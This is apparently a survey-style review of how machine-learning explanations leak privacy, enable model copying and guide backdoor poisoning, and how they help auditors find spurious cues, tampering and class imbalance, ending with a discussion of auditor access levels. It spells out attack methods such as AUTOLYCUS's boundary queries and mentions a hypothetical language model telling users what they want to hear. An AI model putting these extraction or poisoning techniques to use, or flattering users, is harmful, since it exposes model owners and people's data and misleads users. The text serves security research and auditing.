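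The survey distinguishes five ways to obtain an explanation:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The service returns it | A prediction arrives with its LIME weights |
| The attacker derives it | The attacker explains its own copy of the model |
| It leaks from another user | Someone steals a customer's stored report |
| It comes from privileged access | An insider uses quantities from training |
| The owner publishes a simplified model | Anyone can study the published version |

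An observer who trains a substitute head on φ and then explains that head belongs in the second row. The owner can't prevent this by switching off its explanation service. The survey excludes gradient leakage in distributed training because those gradients are not explanations, so it doesn't cover counting labels in front-layer updates.

It also proposes measuring the damage an explanation does as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, with everything else held the same. Many studies don't isolate this difference. For example, Liu and colleagues altered the image regions that an explanation ranked highest or lowest, then used the change in the model's confidence to infer whether the image was in the training data. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.915–0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a version that chose the regions without any explanation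 also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from querying the model with many altered images.

Liu and colleagues' attack identified 2.2–3.7% of members at a setting where it misclassified only 0.1% of non-members as members. That share is small, but an attacker may need only a few people whose membership is nearly certain. Defending the predictions alone didn't help much. With MemGuard, which disguises confidence scores, the attack's AUC was still 0.872–0.885 because the explanations were unprotected. DeepLeak, another study in the survey, protected the explanations themselves by clipping them, masking them or adding noise. This reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

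Training with differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it doesn't protect the person who asks for an explanation. If the explanation of a linear model consists of exact Shapley values, for example, an attacker who obtains it can reconstruct that person's data without error. The owner therefore has to treat the explanation as private data, restrict access to it and delete it when it's no longer needed.

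### Copying a model from its explanations

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used LIME and SHAP to copy models that return only a label and an explanation. For tables of data, LIME reports the range of values within which each feature supports the prediction. The attacker changes an important feature so that it falls just outside this range, submits the new record, and trains their own model on the answers. Random queries would rarely fall so close to a boundary. In one example, a model that recommends crops received a humidity of 91.71, and the attacker used the explanation to choose 88.49 for the next query.

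The table compares the number of queries with the number made in earlier attacks that don't use explanations. Agreement is the share of test records that the copy and the original label the same way.

| Data and model | Earlier attacks: queries | Agreement | AUTOLYCUS: queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, decision tree | 246 or 361 | 100% | 10 (LIME) | 100% |
| Iris flowers, logistic regression | 644 | 100% | 100 (LIME) | 100% |
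| Adult income, logistic regression | 1,485 | 100% | 1,000 (SHAP) | 99.8% |
| Adult income, decision tree | 18,323 or 244,188 | 100% | 1,000 (SHAP) | 93.7% |

The largest reductions in queries are less impressive than they look. The Iris dataset has only 150 flowers in three classes. On the income data, the earlier attacks copied the tree perfectly, while AUTOLYCUS got about one label in 16 wrong. The attacks also differ in more than their use of explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. According to the 2026 survey, one request for an explanation can make the server run its model many times. With 1,000 altered copies per explanation, ten LIME queries would require about 10,000 runs.

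AUTOLYCUS worked best on simple models. According to the survey, LIME and SHAP explanations of single pixels did not give enough information to copy an image classifier. More precise explanations are more dangerous. The survey cites Milli and colleagues, who needed ten gradient explanations to train a copy of an MNIST network to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

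Someone who already has the front layers would need less. Suppose the hidden head is a single linear layer with weights w_ck from unit k to class c. The gradient of the class score is then

∂s_c/∂x = Σ_k w_ck · ∂φ_k/∂x.

The observer can calculate every ∂φ_k/∂x, so only the weights are unknown. In the fully connected MNIST network of Wang and colleagues, φ could end at the second hidden layer, which has 64 units. One gradient explanation would give 784 equations, one per pixel, for the 64 weights of a class. The weights of inactive units do not appear in these equations, and some equations may duplicate others, so the observer might need several images.

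LIME explanations could serve the same purpose, though less precisely. They add up in the same way, so the observer could explain each visible unit and look for the combination that matches the owner's explanation of the class score. With 60 superpixels per image, two images would give 120 equations. Random errors in LIME could make the solution unreliable, and the calculation would fail if the owner explained probabilities instead of scores. But released explanations could in principle reveal details that accuracy on ordinary images can't, such as whether the hidden head relies on whiskers or ears.

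Limiting queries slows this kind of copying, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts, and explanations reduce the number needed. Slightly distorting the explanations isn't a reliable alternative. The survey describes an attack on image classifiers in which a simple distortion changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Explanations as a guide to poisoning

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers have made backdoors in malware classifiers more effective by using explanations to find the features that most influence the model. Arazzi and Nocera did something similar in their federated transfer learning scheme, which freezes the front layers. Because those layers never change, their updates contain nothing to count. Freezing them therefore prevents the leak that Wang and colleagues considered, but it does not prevent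 the backdoor.

One defence, XRand, adds randomness to the feature rankings before the service releases them. The survey reports that XRand's developers tested it against explanation-guided backdoors, but it has not been validated against model copying, membership inference or reconstruction. It also can't affect explanations that attackers compute themselves.

Wang and colleagues suggest using label counting to defend against poisoning. Poisoned examples would act like a rare label that only malicious clients hold, so a sudden trace of that label in the global update would be a warning. However, the defender needs examples of the poison to produce a reference update for detecting this trace. The method could therefore recognise a known attack but would probably miss a new one.

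## Use in audits

An auditor would use class features to check whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a spurious cue (like the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf photographs), a protected attribute (such as a person's ethnic origin), or a pattern that an attacker has planted. Researchers have used explanations to expose spurious cues and tampering in several experiments, but they always had the complete classifier.

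### Tracing and correcting mistakes

Guo and colleagues used LEMNA to find out why their classifiers made mistakes. One network missed a function that starts with the byte 31. They traced the error to the bytes 50 fd in the preceding instruction, a jump that almost always occurs in the middle of a function. Another network wrongly predicted that a new function started after a "return" instruction. A "return" usually comes at the end of a function, but the compiler had put this one in the middle to optimise the code.

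The PDF classifier made its mistakes because it relied on JavaScript as a sign of malware. It classified a malicious file as harmless when injected characters had set both JavaScript features to zero, and it flagged a harmless file that contained JavaScript.

To correct such mistakes, Guo and colleagues made several copies of each misclassified input and replaced the five most misleading features with random values. They then added the copies to the training data and retrained the network.

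| Classifier | False negatives before | After | False positives before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDF files | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

On the 3,000 PDF files in the test set, the error rate fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. It is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the misclassified inputs came from this test set. If they did, the network was retrained on altered copies of the same files used to measure its improvement, and it might improve less on new files. A comparison with copies that had five random features changed would also have shown how much LEMNA's ranking contributed. The number of copies must also be chosen carefully, because adding copies for false positives can increase false negatives, and vice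 versa.

### A source tag in the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known spurious cue found this way. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well.

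LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

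Checking explanations one by one takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which uses spectral clustering to group the LRP explanations of all the images in a class. In a common form of spectral clustering, S is the matrix of similarities between explanations and D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. The matrix D − S has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no similarity to the rest. Real groups overlap a little, so an analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a clear gap.

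For "horse", SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; source tags in portrait images; and source tags in landscape images. The tags probably formed two groups because they appear in different places in the two formats. SpRAy made the tags easier to spot, but a person still had to decide that they have nothing to do with horses.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of non-square ones. The padding around aeroplanes is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the explanations for all 20 classes by eye.

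### Locating tampering in an input

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether explanations can locate a deliberately altered part of an image. They attacked the Inception v3 network with crops of 112 of their own photographs. For each attack, they chose one region and repeatedly nudged its pixels in the direction given by the gradient until the network classified the image as "wolf spider". This produced 608 altered images whose changes looked like faint noise or were hard to see.

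They then explained each wrong answer with LIME, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For LIME they took between one and 20 of the highest-ranked superpixels, and for the other methods the same number of pixels. In each comparison, they ranked the three methods by how well the selected pixels overlapped the attacked region.

| Method | Mean rank by Jaccard index (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|
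| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.06 |
| Plain gradients | 2.58 |

These ranks show which method came closest to the attacked region, but not how much of it each method found. The test also favours LIME, because an algorithm drew the attacked regions as connected patches of similar colour, and LIME's superpixels are the same kind of patch. The gradient methods can pick scattered pixels, so averaging their gradients over the same superpixels would have been fairer. The random baseline was at the same disadvantage because it picked single pixels.

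An attack on one image also differs from a backdoor, which can affect many images. Göpfert and colleagues knew that every image had been altered, but an auditor looking for a backdoor may never see one with the trigger.

Results from malware and image classifiers are less encouraging. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) compared the features that attackers changed with the features that explanation methods afterwards ranked as important. For the average model, 45% of the altered inputs showed only a weak link between the two, and 36% of the individual changes counted towards the original label. Amich and Eshete treat this mainly as a weakness of the attacks, but the explanations could also have missed the features that mattered. An auditor who relied on them to find the tampering would often examine the wrong features.

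### Explanations for security analysts

Even a correct explanation may be hard to act on. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), LIME's explanation of why a network marked an alert as "important" includes the fact that a feature called SignatureIDSimilarity is no greater than 0.01. An analyst would still have to work out what that means for the incident. Kumar and Thing's EXP-SEC framework is designed to do this automatically, by isolating the packets that probably caused the alert and translating the important features into terms that analysts use.

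LIME, SHAP and LEMNA remain unstable on security data. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran each method with two random seeds and measured how many of the ten highest-ranked features the two runs shared. The table adds the overlap expected between two random lists.

| Data | Features | Random lists | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
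| PDF files | 135 | 7% | 12% | 17% | 38% |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 26% | 56% | 77% | 70% |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 26% | 42% | 53% | 74% |

LIME did little better than chance on PDF files. LEMNA was more stable than LIME on all three datasets, unlike in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison. However, it took about 38 minutes to explain the PDF test set, while LIME took about three. The 2026 comparison omits LEMNA for data with more than two classes on the grounds that LEMNA doesn't support such data, although Guo and colleagues' design fits a separate mixture to each class.

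Shreekumar and colleagues propose XSEC, a classifier that explains its own decisions. During training, it learns several prototypes, or typical patterns, for each class and, for each prototype, a mask that selects a small set of features. To explain a decision, it adds up the masks of the predicted class's best-matching prototypes, weighted by similarity. The masks stay fixed after training, so the owner has a list of features for each class before any input arrives. A given model and input always produce the same explanation, and explaining the PDF test set took about three seconds.

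The masks reduce accuracy somewhat. XSEC misclassified 1.05% of PDF files, seven times as many as the best ordinary networks in the comparison, and wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, against 3.1% for a convolutional network. An outside auditor can't add XSEC to a finished classifier, because the owner has to train the model with it from the start.

In the XSEC paper's network intrusion data, the most useful features include the minimum "time to live", a counter that limits how many steps a packet can travel. Most harmless traffic has a value of 31, and attack traffic usually has a higher one. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a sign that XSEC finds real differences between the classes, but they also say that the pattern is specific to this dataset and reflects network paths and computer settings. An auditor should therefore worry that the feature may be a spurious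 cue like the source tag, and that the classifier could fail on another network.

### What the front layers alone can show

An auditor who has only φ can test whether the activations contain information about a cue. The head can't use information that φ has discarded, but it may not use everything that φ keeps. The early layers of Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network presumably responded to the lettering in the source tag, because early filters detect edges all over the image. Yet cutting off the tag hardly changed the network's decision. An auditor who saw only those layers might wrongly conclude that the network relied on the tag.

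Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give a hypothetical example involving political opinion, which some anti-discrimination laws protect. An auditor wants to know whether a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Trying out conversations can only produce examples of how the model behaves. If a probe can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently.

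The strength of this evidence depends on the probe. Suppose an activation a is 2 for every conservative and either 1 or 3, equally often, for liberals, and the groups are the same size. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, would give everyone a 50% probability of being liberal because the values are symmetrical around 2. But a head could calculate

max(0, a − 2) + max(0, 2 − a),

which is 0 for every conservative and 1 for every liberal. The auditor should therefore try non-linear probes as well before concluding that the information has gone.

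The position of the cut also matters, because early layers keep most of the detail in an input. A good probe will usually find the attribute there, even if a later layer discards it. Mazzone and colleagues' property inference attack, for example, could often detect such an attribute from front-layer gradients. An auditor with only a few front layers will therefore rarely be able to show that a classifier doesn't use the attribute. In vertical federated learning, showing this for one party's layers isn't enough, because another party may supply the attribute.

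Query access would let the auditor test whether the classifier uses the cue. The auditor could paste a source tag onto a picture of a car and check the predicted label, without needing the head's weights. The front layers could help the auditor choose what to paste. For example, the auditor could group the activations of many horse photographs, notice that one group shares a tag, and try the tag on other pictures. Combining the front layers with query access looks promising but still needs testing.

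### Detecting and correcting class imbalance

After their 2019 label attacks, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used label counting to detect class imbalance. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* describes a monitor that estimates how many training examples of each class went into a round, so that an administrator can react when some classes are rare. Rare classes can matter most. A wearable device, for example, needs to recognise abnormal heart rates even though they are much less common than normal ones.

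The monitor trains the current model on auxiliary examples of one class at a time, as in the 2019 attack. Let n be the number of auxiliary examples per class, K the number of selected clients, T their total number of examples and G the change in a weight of the global model. With w_p and w_n again the typical changes caused by the class itself and by other classes, the estimated number of examples is

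(n·K·G − T·w_n) / (w_p − w_n).

The monitor averages this over weights for which w_p is clearly larger in size than w_n. Clients must report their total number of examples, but not the number in each class.

Wang and colleagues used 32 auxiliary examples per class, which they contrast with more than 10,000 examples per client. The 10,000 figure doesn't fit their setup, because dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 100 clients without repeats gives each client only 600.

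The reported cosine similarity between the estimated and true class mix averages above 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. This is less impressive than it sounds. The test used 20 clients selected by the server, each with a random number of classes. With ten classes, guessing that all are equally common would score about 0.96 if every client had the same total number of examples, or 0.99 if every client had the same number of examples of each class it held. The measure is also insensitive to errors on rare classes. If nine classes have 100 examples each and the tenth has one, estimating ten for the tenth class still gives a similarity above 0.999.

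When the same imbalance persists over several rounds, the system switches to a new loss function, Ratio Loss. For an example of class p, it is

−(1 + 0.1·R_p)·log(probability of class p),

where R_p is the average size of w_p relative to w_n. This ratio tends to be larger for rare classes, so mistakes on them count more. A class with a ratio of 20 gets a weight of 3, and a class with a ratio of 5 gets 1.5. The table compares accuracy on the rare classes under ordinary cross-entropy and Ratio Loss, when the most common class has 10 or 100 times as many examples as the rarest.

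| Data | Cross-entropy, 10:1 | Ratio Loss, 10:1 | Cross-entropy, 100:1 | Ratio Loss, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | 74.32% | 88.48% | 18.48% | 41.45% |
| MNIST | 90.19% | 92.05% | 46.84% | 56.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.43% | 29.77% | 0.97% | 3.03% |
| Fer2013 | 23.59% | 25.55% | 2.41% | 2.95% |

The improvement on FEMNIST is large, but on CIFAR-10 and Fer2013 the network still misses nearly all examples of the rare classes at 100:1. The results also provide little evidence about the monitor, because Ratio Loss uses the measured ratios rather than the estimated counts.

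The monitor uses only the weights into the output layer because, as Wang and colleagues explain, all classes share the earlier layers, an obstacle they had also described in 2019. They say the monitor poses no threat to clients' privacy, although their earlier paper presented a very similar calculation as an attack. The estimate covers all selected clients together, but a rare label could still identify a participant.

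### How much access auditors get

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. This access shows how the actual system behaves and is less risky for the owner than deeper access. An auditor who has only the front layers has less than this minimum.

Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them insufficient for a rigorous audit. They distinguish several levels of access:

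| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as activations |
| White-box | Read all weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the complete model without being able to copy its weights |
| Outside-the-box | Study training data, code, documents and internal test results |

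The main argument against relying on queries alone is that they can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, since no one can try every input. A system may also pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for only those cases. Model owners can also manipulate explanations to make harmful decisions look harmless. With white-box access to the model's internals, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures and probes to look for particular information. Outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, helps trace a problem to its source. An auditor with the PASCAL VOC photographs, for example, could have checked how often source tags appeared in each class.

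According to Casper and colleagues, developers may refuse access because they fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which others could then misuse. An audit could also expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal claims. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They are critics of the developers, so their account of the developers' motives may be incomplete.

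To limit leaks, they propose that auditors could send their analyses to the developer's servers or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are standard in financial auditing, could add protection.

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, auditing had no widely accepted standards. New York City already required bias audits of automated hiring tools. The publicly known outside audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied on black-box access and some documents, though access may have widened since.

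Casper and colleagues also think that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to create a serious security risk. A developer might therefore offer the front layers as a compromise, but an auditor would learn more about what the classifier uses from ordinary queries. De facto white-box access would be better still, because the auditor could run integrated gradients or LRP on the complete network while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.
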